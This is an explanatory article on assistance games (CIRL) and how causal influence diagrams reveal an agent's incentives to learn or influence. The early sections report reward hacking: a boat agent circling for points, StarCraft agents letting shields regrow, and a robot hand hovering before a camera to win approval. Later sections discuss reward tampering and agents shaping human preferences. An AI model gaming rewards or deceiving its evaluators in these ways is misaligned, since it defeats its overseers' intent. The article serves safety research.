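# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning represented as an influence diagram

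## What are assistance games and causal influence diagrams?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of an AI agent that works for a human without initially knowing what the human prefers. It is a two-player game in which the human and the agent receive the same reward, determined by the human's preferences. Only the human knows those preferences, so the agent has to infer them from what the human does. Many researchers now call such a game an assistance game. A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as a graph, with arrows for cause and effect and special symbols for choices and payoffs. Researchers can often use such a diagram of an assistance game to tell what the agent could gain by learning or by influencing, before they assign any numerical values.

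### The trouble with writing an objective down

Designers usually give an AI agent its goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what happens. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time, so a badly chosen rule can lead to behaviour the designers don't want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) begins by quoting Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with need to be certain that its built-in goal is "the purpose which we really desire". The paper also gives a textbook example in which a vacuum cleaner earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely.

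Real systems do similar things. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the people who built them, many of them cases of reward hacking, in which an agent finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. In one, an agent was trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. In the strategy game StarCraft II, designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields, which grow back. The agents learned to let the shields recover so that they could damage them again.

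The learning algorithm worked in both cases, so better algorithms don't help. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives two reasons to expect them to make matters worse: people deploy more capable systems where more is at stake, and more capable systems are better at exploiting the gap between the stated objective and the intended one.

Having a person judge the results does not fully solve the problem, because a system rewarded for approval has an incentive to gain approval whether or not it does the task. Dharna and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by having people choose the better of two video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding visual depth cues. Laidlaw, Bronstein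 and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, raise the same objection to rewarding approval in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings. In an assistance game, the payoff depends on what the human actually prefers, regardless of what the human said or clicked.

### From watching to playing

If nobody can write the preferences down, the agent may be able to infer them, and inverse reinforcement learning is the established method for this. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell described it as the opposite of planning, because it starts with behaviour and finds a reward function that the behaviour would maximise. The inference requires an assumption about the person, usually that they act optimally or nearly so. Even then, many reward functions fit the same behaviour (one that gives zero to everything fits all behaviour),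 so the method also needs a rule or prior probabilities for choosing among them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in the plan of inferring the human's reward function and then maximising it. The first is that the agent adopts the human's reward function as its own. If it infers from a human's morning routine that they strongly desire coffee, it will want coffee too, but the human would like it to *make* the coffee. This is easy to fix by defining the agent's objective from the start as reward for the human, and having the agent learn from observation what that reward is.

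The second, deeper flaw is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the human does the task as though nobody were watching. But efficiently making one cup of coffee is a poor way to teach coffee-making. A human who knows that the agent is learning might explain the steps or point out where the spare coffee is, and the agent might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Standard inverse reinforcement learning can't represent these interactions because only the agent makes choices with the other party in mind, so CIRL models both as players in a game.

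### The formal definition

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state of the world and the current actions. In symbols, with $H$ marking the human's actions and no mark on the agent's,

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^H, \mathcal{A}\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle.$$

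A small example about office supplies shows what each symbol stands for. The human makes two items, then the agent makes many more, and the only unknown is how much the human values paperclips relative to staples.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the office-supplies game |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{S}$ | The possible states of the world | Paperclips and staples in stock, and the round |
| $\mathcal{A}^H$, $\mathcal{A}$ | The actions open to the human and to the agent | Human: two items in any mix. Agent: 90 of one kind, or 50 of each |
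| $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a)$ | The transition function: how likely each next state is, given the current state and both actions | New items join the stock |
| $\Theta$ | The possible values of the preference parameter $\theta$, which only the human observes | Any number from 0 to 1 |
| $R(s, a^H, a; \theta)$ | The reward, which depends on $\theta$ | $\theta$ times the paperclips made, plus $1-\theta$ times the staples |
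| $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ | The distribution over starting states and preferences | Say, no stock, and every $\theta$ equally likely |
| $\gamma$ | The discount factor, from 0 to 1: how much later rewards count | Can be 1, since the game is short |

Play begins with a random draw of a starting state and a value of $\theta$ from $P_0$. The human sees $\theta$ and the agent does not. At each step both players see the state and choose their actions, both earn $R(s_t, a^H_t, a_t; \theta)$, and each sees what the other did. (The agent earns this reward without being shown it; otherwise the number would often give $\theta$ away.) The transition function then produces the next state. A policy is a player's complete rule for choosing actions. The human's policy $\pi^H$ can use the history of the game and $\theta$, the agent's policy $\pi$ only the history. The best pair of policies is the one that maximises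 the expected discounted sum

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a_t; \theta)\right].$$

Suppose the agent in the office had to act with no evidence about $\theta$. If every value of $\theta$ is equally likely, the average is one half, so 90 paperclips have an expected value of 45, and so do 90 staples. Fifty of each are worth 50 whatever $\theta$ is, so the agent should make 50 of each. If it knew that $\theta$ was 0.9, it could make 90 paperclips worth 81, but its only evidence about $\theta$ is the human's two items.

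How much the agent can make of the clue depends on two things it brings to the game. One is the prior, its initial probability distribution over the human's preferences, which comes from $P_0$. The other is the human model, or likelihood: its assumption about how the human behaves given each possible set of preferences. Bayes' rule combines them. If $b(\theta)$ is the agent's belief before it sees the human's action, its belief afterwards is

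$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, b(\theta).$$

If the human makes two staples, that is strong evidence that they prefer staples if they always make their favourite item, but no evidence if they pick at random. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this dependence on the human's entire policy a distinctive feature of assistance games. The formal game assumes that both players know $P_0$, and an agent that computes its best response also needs the right $\pi^H$. In practice a designer has to supply or train both, and the definition doesn't guarantee that either fits the actual person.

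### Where the game and its names come from

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a predecessor of CIRL, the "hidden goal Markov decision process". In it, a person pursues one of a finite set of goals, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and an assistant sees the person's actions but not the goal. All rewards are measured from the person's point of view. An earlier conference paper by Fern and colleagues, under the same title, already treated the goal as the hidden part of the state. Models of assistance therefore included both the shared payoff and the private knowledge before 2016. In the 2014 definition, however, the person's policy is a fixed part of the model, like the transition function, and need not be optimal in any sense. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard their game as more general because the human also chooses a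 policy, and can therefore choose to teach.

The newer name had caught on by 2020. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), which extends assistance games to several humans with different payoffs, describes them as "also known as" CIRL games. Hadfield-Menell, however, told Filan that CIRL is a subclass of assistance games and "the simplest base case". The distinction makes no practical difference when there is one human, one agent and fixed preferences.

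For years, examples of assistance games had around ten possible reward functions or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues then studied a Minecraft game in which the human wants to build a particular house and the agent must help without knowing which of more than $10^{400}$ possible plans the human has in mind. Playing with a simulated human, their agent placed about 27 percent of the finished structure and cut the human's building actions from roughly 200 to 158. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game. Their guarantee is relative to a fraction $1-1/e$, about 63 percent, of what the best joint policies could have earned, and they proved that improving on this fraction is computationally intractable.

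### Causal influence diagrams

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where Ronald Howard and James Matheson used them to help people make better decisions. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026), Daphne Koller and Brian Milch later extended the diagrams to settings with several players, and more recent work connected them to Judea Pearl's theory of causation. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the diagrams for a different purpose, to predict how a machine will behave if it has learned to do well at the objective its designers gave it.

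A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. Chance nodes, drawn as circles, are variables that describe the world. Decision nodes, drawn as squares, are an agent's choices. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, are the payoffs whose sum the agent maximises. The arrows never form a loop. An arrow into a chance or utility node represents causal influence. An arrow into a decision node, usually dotted, is an information link that represents what the agent knows when it chooses.

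*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls a variable observable at a decision if it has an information link to that decision, and latent otherwise. In the paper's example, an AI system receives readings of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and must answer questions about the weather. Whether the sun was shining is latent, but sunshine influences the readings, so the system can make a good guess. An agent in an assistance game is in much the same position. It never sees the human's preferences, but it does see the human behaviour they influence.

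A policy supplies the rule that the diagram leaves out at each decision node, by giving the probability of each choice for each combination of observed values. Given a policy, every variable has a probability distribution, and the policy's value is the expected total of the utility nodes. An optimal policy is one with the highest value. Incentive analysis is about optimal policies, so it describes an idealised agent that already understands its situation. How well it predicts a real system depends on how closely that system resembles this ideal optimiser.

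The diagram below shows the first three steps of a Markov decision process, the usual setting for reinforcement learning. It closely follows the one in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019). States S are chance nodes, actions A are decisions and rewards R are utilities. The dotted lines are information links.

```
R1        R2        R3
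^         ^         ^
|         |         |
S1 -----> S2 -----> S3
:       ^ :       ^
:      /  :      /
v     /   v     /
A1 --+    A2 --+
```

Each state produces a reward and, together with the action, the next state. The agent sees the current state before it acts. A solid arrow from S1 to S2 means only that S1 may affect S2, by an unspecified amount. A missing arrow is a stronger claim because it rules out a direct effect. There is no directed path from A1 to R1, so the first action cannot change the first reward. There is also no arrow from S1 to S3, so the first state can affect the third only through the second, and an agent that knows the current state gains nothing by remembering earlier ones.

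A diagram is also most likely to be wrong about the arrows it leaves out. In this diagram, the agent's actions cannot affect the rule that turns states into rewards. If that rule is a program on a computer the agent can reach, the diagram is wrong, and Everitt and colleagues replace it with one in which the reward rule is a variable that changes over time and that the agent can influence. In that diagram, the agent can get more reward by tampering with the rule than by doing its task.

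The same technique can represent an agent's ignorance of the reward rule. The modeller adds a chance node for the unknown parameter, gives it a prior, and draws arrows from it to every reward but no information link from it to any decision. Past rewards now carry evidence about the parameter, so they need information links to later actions. The diagram of an assistance game has a hidden parameter of the same kind, the preference node $\Theta^H$, but the evidence about it comes from a second player's actions.

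### Reading information off the arrows

Information can flow against the direction of the arrows. Smoke is evidence of fire, even though fire causes smoke. A rule called d-separation (the d stands for "directional") determines from the graph alone whether one variable can carry information about another.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use the example of an app that recommends how much to eat on the basis of a step counter. Leave the recommendation aside and take three of the variables:

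step count ← physical activity → fitness

Steps do not cause fitness in this graph, but they are evidence about it, because a high count suggests an active person and active people tend to be fit. If the app could observe physical activity directly, the step count would add no further information about fitness. Physical activity then *blocks* the path between steps and fitness. The same holds for a chain, X → W → Y, where knowing W makes X uninformative about Y. When two arrows meet head to head, X → W ← Y, the path is blocked by default and opens when someone observes W or anything that W causes. For example, a burglar and an earthquake can each set off an alarm. Ordinarily the one is no evidence about the other, but once the alarm has rung, learning that there was an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. Two variables are d-separated, given a set of observations, if every path between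 them is blocked.

With the recommendation back in the diagram, the rule can identify information the app doesn't need. For example, the app might also estimate walking distance from the step count alone. Every path from that estimate to fitness that doesn't go through the recommendation goes through the step count, which the app already observes. The estimate is therefore useless for choosing a recommendation, and we can tell this without knowing any probabilities.

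### Adding functions and probabilities

A graph alone doesn't show how strongly one variable affects another, or whether the effect is positive or negative. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues specify this with a structural causal influence model, written $\langle \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{E}, F, P \rangle$. $\mathcal{G}$ is the diagram, and $\mathcal{E}$ contains one background variable for each node that represents everything the modeller left out. For every node except the decision, $F$ contains a function that determines the node's value from the values of its parents and its background variable. $P$ is a probability distribution over the background variables, which are independent of one another and are the model's only source of randomness.

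Attaching probabilities to the graph this way makes it possible to give exact answers to questions about what would have happened otherwise. Take a system that picks posts for a user, where the posts affect both the user's opinions and the number of clicks, and opinions affect clicks too. The designers may want to know how often this user would have clicked on the same posts if different posts had first changed the user's opinions. To find out, they keep the background variables as they were, change the posts only where they affect opinions, and recompute the clicks. Average click rates cannot answer this question, and the difference between serving a user's tastes and shaping them depends on this kind of comparison.

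Everitt and colleagues therefore say that a *model* has an incentive if the incentive is present under that model's particular functions and probabilities, and that a *graph* admits an incentive if at least one model that fits the graph has it. If the graph does not admit an incentive, as with the walking-distance estimate, no choice of functions or probabilities can create it. But a model can lack an incentive that its graph admits. For example, the diet app's graph allows the step count to be useful, but if the counter is broken and shows random figures, the count is worthless even though the graph is unchanged.

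The probabilities in an assistance game's influence diagram include the prior over the human's preferences and the model of how the human acts, which are the two parts a designer is most likely to get wrong. If the diagram has an arrow from the human's preferences to the human's actions, the agent can learn about the preferences from the actions. Whether it learns anything, and whether what it learns is true, depends on the probabilities attached to that arrow. So for each incentive people hope such an agent will have, especially the incentives to learn from the human and defer to them, one has to check whether it follows from the graph alone or also requires the right probabilities.

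## How is the assistance game drawn as an influence diagram?

In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt and colleagues draw the assistance game by adding two kinds of node to the diagram of a Markov decision process. One is the preference node $\Theta^H$, a chance node whose value is the $\theta$ of the formal definition. The other is the human's action $A^H_i$ at each step $i$, a decision node like the agent's action $A_i$. Both players try to maximise the sum of the same reward nodes. Without the information links, three steps look like this:

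```
ΘH ---+-----------+-----------+
      |           |           |
      v           v           v
      R1          R2          R3
      ^           ^           ^
      |           |           |
      S1 -------> S2 -------> S3
                  ^           ^
                  |           |
      A1H, A1 ----+           |
                  A2H, A2 ----+
```

The information links into each decision show what the player observes when making it. The human observes $\Theta^H$ and the current state. The agent observes the current state and what the human has done so far, but its decisions have no links from $\Theta^H$ or any reward.

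### What the arrows assume

Each reward $R_i = R(S_i; \Theta^H)$ depends on the current state and the human's preferences. A single preference node has an arrow to every reward, so the human's preferences stay the same throughout the game.

The 2016 definition also lets the reward depend on both players' actions, but the diagram has no arrows from actions to rewards. This omission matters little, because the state can include a record of what the players just did. In the office-supplies game, $S_2$ can record the two items the human has made, so that $R_2$ includes the reward for them, and $R_3$ can include the reward for the agent's batch in the same way.

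Both actions have arrows into the next state because the players act in the same world. The human's action changes the stock of office supplies as well as giving the agent evidence. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) draw a "direct learning" diagram that also covers CIRL, but they assume that the human's data does not affect the state. This assumption fits a person filling in a questionnaire better than a person making coffee, because making coffee changes the state.

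The link from $\Theta^H$ to the human's actions means that the human knows their own preferences completely from the first step. The diagram therefore doesn't describe someone who is still finding out whether they like staples. The links from the states to the actions mean that both players see everything relevant about the world. For an agent with a partial view, Everitt and colleagues replace the link from the state with one from a separate observation node.

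The links from the human's actions to the agent's decisions depend on the order of play. In the 2016 game, the players move simultaneously, so the agent cannot use $A^H_1$ until it chooses $A_2$. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, they take turns, and the agent sees the human's action before choosing its own in the same step. Either way, the agent should remember the state in which the human acted. For example, if the office had run out of wire for paperclips, the agent could not infer what the human likes from seeing them make two staples.

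### What the missing arrows rule out

No directed path leads from the agent's actions to $\Theta^H$, so the agent can't change the human's preferences, although it can influence the human's actions by changing the state the human responds to. The diagram therefore can't represent, for example, a recommender system that gives its users tastes that are easier to satisfy. Modelling that possibility requires a separate preference node for each step, with an arrow from $A_1$ to $\Theta^H_2$.

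Changing preferences do not by themselves require that arrow. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the preferences differ from round to round but fix the whole sequence before play begins. In their game, the human may lose interest in staples over the winter, but the agent cannot cause that change.

The diagram also has no arrow between $\Theta^H$ and the first state, so it treats them as independent. In the formal game they can be correlated, because $P_0$ is a joint distribution over starting states and preferences. For example, an agent that starts in an office with forty boxes of staples might reasonably conclude something about the person who works there. The modeller has to add an arrow to allow this inference.

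The diagram has no link from $\Theta^H$ to the agent's decisions, so the agent has to rely on its prior and what it can infer about the preferences from the human's behaviour. If the agent observed $\Theta^H$ directly, it would know its reward function, and the human's actions would matter only for their effects on the world.

The agent could easily learn $\theta$ if it saw its rewards. Suppose that $\theta$ is 0.8 and the human makes two paperclips, which are worth 1.6. If the diagram had a link from $R_2$ to $A_2$, the agent could divide this reward by two and know $\theta$ exactly before making anything, without any theory of how humans behave. The diagram therefore has no links from rewards to the agent's decisions. Everitt and colleagues note that one could add such links for the human, but the human already knows $\Theta^H$ and the state, so they would learn nothing new from the reward.

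As a result, the agent may not know how well it has done even when the game is over. Suppose it starts with every value of $\theta$ equally likely and correctly assumes that the human always makes their favourite item. After seeing two paperclips, it can infer that $\theta$ is above one half, and its best estimate is 0.75. Ninety paperclips then have an expected value of 67.5, against 50 for the mixed batch, so it makes the paperclips. The 92 paperclips at the end are worth 73.6, but the agent can infer only that their value is between 46 and 92.

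An agent can maximise a reward it never sees by averaging over its beliefs. For each action, it computes the reward under every possible $\theta$ and weights each result by how probable it thinks that $\theta$ is. Everitt and colleagues call an agent's utility "a kind of fiction", since many trained systems receive no reward once they are in use. In their view, a utility node belongs in the diagram if treating the system as an optimiser of that quantity predicts its behaviour. They had also written that a system that no longer receives reward still acts as if it were optimising its training reward. When a reader objected that training can produce a system with some other objective, one of them agreed that they should weaken the claim.

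### The same preferences, routed through feedback

Reward modelling is the closest relative of the assistance game among the designs that Everitt and colleagues compare. The human gives feedback on the agent's behaviour, such as demonstrations or choices between two attempts. A reward model learns from this feedback how good each state is, and its output is the agent's reward. With $D_i$ for the feedback at step $i$, $G$ for the process that produces it and $M$ for the reward model,

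$$D_i = G(S_1, A_1, \ldots, S_i, A_i; \Theta^H), \qquad R_i = M(S_i \mid D_1, \ldots, D_{i-1}).$$

If the feedback $D_i$ replaces the human's action $A^H_i$, the two diagrams have almost the same nodes. The arrows differ as follows.

| | Assistance game | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| From preferences to what the human provides | Yes | Yes |
| From preferences to reward | Directly | Only through the feedback |
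| What the human provides then affects | The next state and the agent's later decisions | Later rewards |
| How the agent's earlier actions affect what the human provides | By changing the situation in which the human acts | By being what the human judges |
| Does the agent see its reward? | Never | Yes |

The second row matters most. Suppose a human prefers staples, with $\theta$ at 0.2, but picks paperclips by mistake. In reward modelling, the model learns from the mistake to score paperclips highly, so an agent that makes 90 of them earns a high reward. In the assistance game, the mistake can mislead the agent but can't change the reward. Ninety paperclips still earn a reward of 18, while 90 staples would have earned 72. An agent that trusts the human's choice will make paperclips under either design, so the human is no better off for now. But in the assistance game the agent is wrong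 about $\theta$, and further evidence could correct it.

The reward-modelling diagram also contains a path from the agent's action through the feedback to the reward. The simulated hand that hovered in front of the camera got reward through this path. Its action affected what people saw, their choices trained the reward model, and the model rewarded the hand for looking as though it had grasped the object.

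### Why the preference node has to stay

A modeller might leave out $\Theta^H$ because the agent cannot observe it in one diagram and it reaches the reward only through feedback in the other. Modellers often remove nodes, which statisticians call marginalising out a variable. For example, the diagram of reward modelling has no node for the reward model. The feedback affects the model and the model affects the reward, so a single arrow from feedback to reward covers both steps.

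It works for a link in a chain, but not for a common cause. Everitt and colleagues point out that without $\Theta^H$ the diagram of reward modelling couldn't represent the correlation between one piece of feedback and the next. Suppose someone asks the human twice which item they prefer, and each time the human answers "paperclips" with probability $\theta$. If every $\theta$ is equally likely, the chance of that answer is one half. But if the first answer was "paperclips", the chance that the second will be too rises to

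$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\theta]} = \frac{1/3}{1/2} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The first answer doesn't cause the second. They agree because the same preferences lie behind both.

Using an arrow from the first answer to the second instead would reproduce the two thirds but get interventions wrong. If a software fault overwrites the first answer with "paperclips", the overwritten answer is no evidence about the human, so the chance for the second answer stays at one half. The arrow would wrongly imply that the fault changes what the human says next.

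In the assistance game, the preference node also connects the human's actions to the rewards. Without this node, but with the other arrows unchanged, the two paperclips the human made would affect later rewards only by being in stock. An agent that can see the stock would learn nothing more about those rewards from knowing that the human chose to make the paperclips.

### Is the human a player or part of the environment?

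Everitt and colleagues draw the human's action as a decision node. The result is a multi-agent influence diagram, in which several players have their own decisions and payoffs. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) illustrates these diagrams with a job market. A worker knows whether they are hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. The firm's hiring system sees the degree but not the temperament. The arrows are arranged much as in an assistance game, with one player knowing a hidden fact and acting on it, and the other seeing only the action. The payoffs are different, because a job is worth 5 to any worker but the firm loses 2 if it hires a lazy one, so lazy workers have a reason to pass for hard-working ones.

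Economists call this a signalling game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the assistance game as one, with the human as the sender and the agent as the receiver. The key difference it identifies is that the receiver in an assistance game aims to maximise the sender's utility. The human therefore lacks the lazy worker's reason to mislead.

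The alternative is to draw the human's action as a chance node. It keeps its incoming arrows, but they now stand for ordinary causal influence, and the modeller has to supply a fixed rule for how the human behaves. The assistance model of Fern and colleagues does this, and so do Laidlaw and colleagues when they fix a human policy and look for the agent's best response to it. The probability of everything in the first step shows what is at stake. If the starting state is independent of the preferences, it is

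$$P(\theta)\; P(s_1)\; \pi^H(a^H_1 \mid s_1, \theta)\; \pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\; T(s_2 \mid s_1, a^H_1, a_1).$$

The formula is the same whether the human is drawn as a chance node or as a player. If the human is a chance node, the modeller fixes the rule $\pi^H$ in advance, and only the agent's policy $\pi$ remains to be chosen. If the human is a player, both policies must be chosen, and the best choice of each depends on the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a player because only a player can choose to teach.

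*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions influenced the world in a different way. This gives a test for whether to draw the human as a player or a chance node. In the office example, we could tell the human that the agent will base a batch of 90 on their two items. If they then pick two different items, they are a player. If they still make whatever they happen to need, a chance node describes them well.

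Choosing the wrong type of node can make the analysis unreliable. Kenton and colleagues argue that incentives read from a graph can be trusted only if the rule attached to each chance or utility node doesn't depend on other rules in the model. Their example is a recommender system that earns reward for the clicks that a model of the user predicts. From the graph, the system seems to have no reason to influence the user's opinions. But if the designers trained the user model on past clicks, the way people react to recommendations has already shaped the reward, and the system may adapt to it. A human who adjusts their behaviour after studying how the agent learns breaks the same condition, and a diagram that represents the human with a chance node wouldn't show this.

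When the human's choice is a decision node, the modeller usually solves the game by assuming that the human chooses as well as possible, which people often don't do. This suits a human who is strategic and competent. A chance node is better for one who is imperfect but predictable, because it can hold any behaviour rule, including one estimated from data on real people. Most real users are probably somewhat strategic but not very competent, and neither kind of node represents them well.

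The choice also affects which arrows the human's node needs. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the human's policy depends on the agent's current belief, so the node needs arrows from everything that shaped that belief. Laidlaw and colleagues make the human's policy depend only on the state and $\theta$. They justify this by saying that the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that some optimal human policy has this form. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the agent's belief. Leaving the agent's belief out of the human's policy is a simplification that makes the game easier to scale.

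The human and the agent are hard to tell apart in the diagram because they share a payoff. Kenton and colleagues applied an algorithm that identifies agents from causal experiments to an assistance game in which the human and the agent each make two decisions. The algorithm assigned all four decisions to a single agent, because it groups decisions by the payoff they serve and this game had only one. In such a diagram, the human and the agent differ only in what they know and what they can do.

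### How much to put in a node, and how many steps

The diagram that Kenton and colleagues used has no state nodes, and an arrow runs from each of the four decisions directly to a single utility node. This is a valid way to draw the same kind of game, but it doesn't show whether the human's action changes the world or only informs the agent.

Modellers can also choose how much the hidden node includes. In the signalling version of the game, the human's hidden type covers both their taste and their degree of bounded rationality, meaning how reliably they choose what they like. An agent that sees two staples then has to consider whether the human likes staples or made a mistake. If $\theta$ represents taste alone, the chance of a mistake is part of the human model, and the agent treats it as known.

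Three time steps are an arbitrary number, which Everitt and colleagues chose to make the repeating pattern visible. For some purposes one is enough. In a single round of the game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, the human sees their preferences and acts, the agent sees the action and responds, and both receive the reward:

```
ΘH ....> AH ....> A
|        |        |
+--------+--------+----> R
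```

This small graph contains the hidden preferences, the evidence and the shared payoff. But because the agent moves last, it can't affect what the human does next, or ask a question and use the answer. Adding another human action after the agent's move would show the agent's effect on the human, and adding another agent action after that would show the agent using an answer.

A critic of the 2019 paper questioned whether diagrams of different designs are comparable at all, since so much is left to the modeller. The critic argued that each node stands for a complicated function, and that you learn far more about an AI system from what happens inside the nodes than from how they connect. The critic also said that modellers divide different systems into nodes in different ways, and gave the example of the assistance game and iterated distillation and amplification, a method in which a person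 answers a hard question by putting easier ones to existing AI systems and then trains a stronger system on the result. The critic added that if readers need the text to understand the diagram, perhaps they need only the text.

One author accepted that splitting and combining nodes involves choices, and said that most of the diagrams had gone through several versions. The author attributed the mismatch in the critic's example to the proposals themselves. CIRL specifies little more than that the agent should somehow infer preferences from actions, whereas iterated distillation and amplification includes a fairly detailed training criterion. Drawing both makes this difference easier to notice. The author added that causal influence diagrams have a precise meaning, unlike informal charts of information flow.

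The critic has a point about the contents of the nodes, and later work supplies an example. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) presents a diagram of an agent with a special safety layer, but concedes that it also perfectly fits an agent without one, because the layer changes the functions but not the arrows. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) reports that drawing a related group of safety methods was much harder than expected, and recommends using two diagrams when doing so shows the machine learning system's role more explicitly.

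The comparison with reward modelling is sounder, since both diagrams extend the same Markov decision process. But the reward-modelling diagram shows the learning in the reward, while the CIRL diagram leaves it implicit in the agent's policy. An engineer could build an assistance-game agent by training a separate program to estimate the reward from the human's actions. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues acknowledge that concrete algorithms for direct learning may still use such a reward function. If the agent can affect that program, an accurate diagram of the finished machine may look more like reward modelling than CIRL.

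## What does the agent want to learn, and what can it want to influence?

An agent in an assistance game gets more reward if it knows what the human prefers, and it might also get more if the human came to prefer something easier to provide. Designers hope the agent will learn the preferences without trying to change them. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define three incentives that make this hope precise, and prove that the graph alone is enough to test for each one.

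### Three incentives and their tests

Each definition concerns a single decision, the observations available to it and the utility nodes it can affect.

A variable X has *value of information* if adding an information link from X to the decision would raise the best achievable expected payoff. X cannot be downstream of the decision, because the link would then create a loop. To test whether X can have value of information, the modeller adds the link and checks for d-separation. If the decision and the agent's other observations block every path from X to the utility nodes downstream of the decision, X has no value of information.

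A variable X has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy changes its decision in response to some change in X. The agent doesn't have to observe X itself. To test for a response incentive, the modeller first deletes the information links from all observations that d-separation shows to be useless. If the remaining diagram has no directed path from X to the decision, X has no response incentive.

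A variable can have value of information without a response incentive, or the reverse. Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that uses a program to predict applicants' grades from their high school. Race affects which school an applicant attends, and the school affects the grade. Given the school, race adds no information about the grade, so race has no value of information. There can still be a response incentive on race, because the same applicant, if of another race, might have gone to another school and received a different prediction. If the university hides the school from the program, race can have value of information but no response incentive.

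There is an *instrumental control incentive* on X if the agent can raise its payoff by influencing X. Write $U$ for the total payoff, $o$ for what the agent observes, and $U_{X_d}$ for the payoff if X took the value it would have had under some other decision $d$, while everything else still followed from the actual decision. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o].$$

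The graph allows an incentive to influence a variable X only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. This means that the agent must be able to affect X, and X must affect the agent's utility. Earlier work did not require that the agent be able to affect X. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way of doing so. The broader notion is still useful and is called *value of control*. It applies to any variable the agent would benefit from setting if it could.

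### One decision in the assistance game

The simplest case is the single-round game in which the agent moves last, with the human's action drawn as a chance node. The tests give these results for the agent's decision:

| | Preference node $\Theta^H$ | Human's action $A^H$ |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Possible, since $\Theta^H$ affects the reward directly | Possible, and the agent already observes it |
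| Response incentive | Possible, through $A^H$ | Possible |
| Instrumental control incentive | Impossible, since no path leads there from the agent | Impossible, since the human has already moved |

In the office-supplies game with every $\theta$ equally likely, the agent's batch was worth an average of 50 with no evidence and 67.5 once the agent had seen the human make two of their favourite item. If the agent also knew $\theta$ exactly, it would switch to the mixed batch when $\theta$ was between 4/9 and 5/9, where the human is nearly indifferent, and the average would rise to about 67.8. Knowing $\theta$ adds 17.8 to the average for an agent that has seen nothing, but only 0.3 for one that has watched the human.

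The response incentive is also present. If $\theta$ were 0.1 instead of 0.9, the human would make staples, and so would the agent, even though it can't observe the human's preferences. If the human picked items at random, this incentive would disappear, although the graph would be the same.

The agent can have no instrumental control incentive on $\Theta^H$, but only because the diagram has no arrow through which its actions could affect the human's tastes. Control would still be useful to the agent, because if it could set $\theta$ to 1, it would make 90 paperclips worth 90 every time. Nothing in its objective discourages changing the human's tastes, so the result is only as reliable as the modeller's reasons for leaving that arrow out.

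### From one decision to many

These tests apply to one decision, but an assistance game usually has several, and the agent's incentives at one step can depend on what it does at the others. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives the example of a lock with two dials that opens at 9-9. The agent has an incentive to control the second dial only if it has set the first to 9, because otherwise the second makes no difference.

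Carey therefore defines several versions of each incentive. The strictest requires the incentive to appear whatever policy the agent follows at the other steps, while the weakest requires only that it appear under some policy, good or bad. To test for the weakest version, the modeller can turn every other decision into a chance node, since a chance node can hold any rule, and then apply the one-decision test. If the test rules out an incentive, it rules out every version of it at that step.

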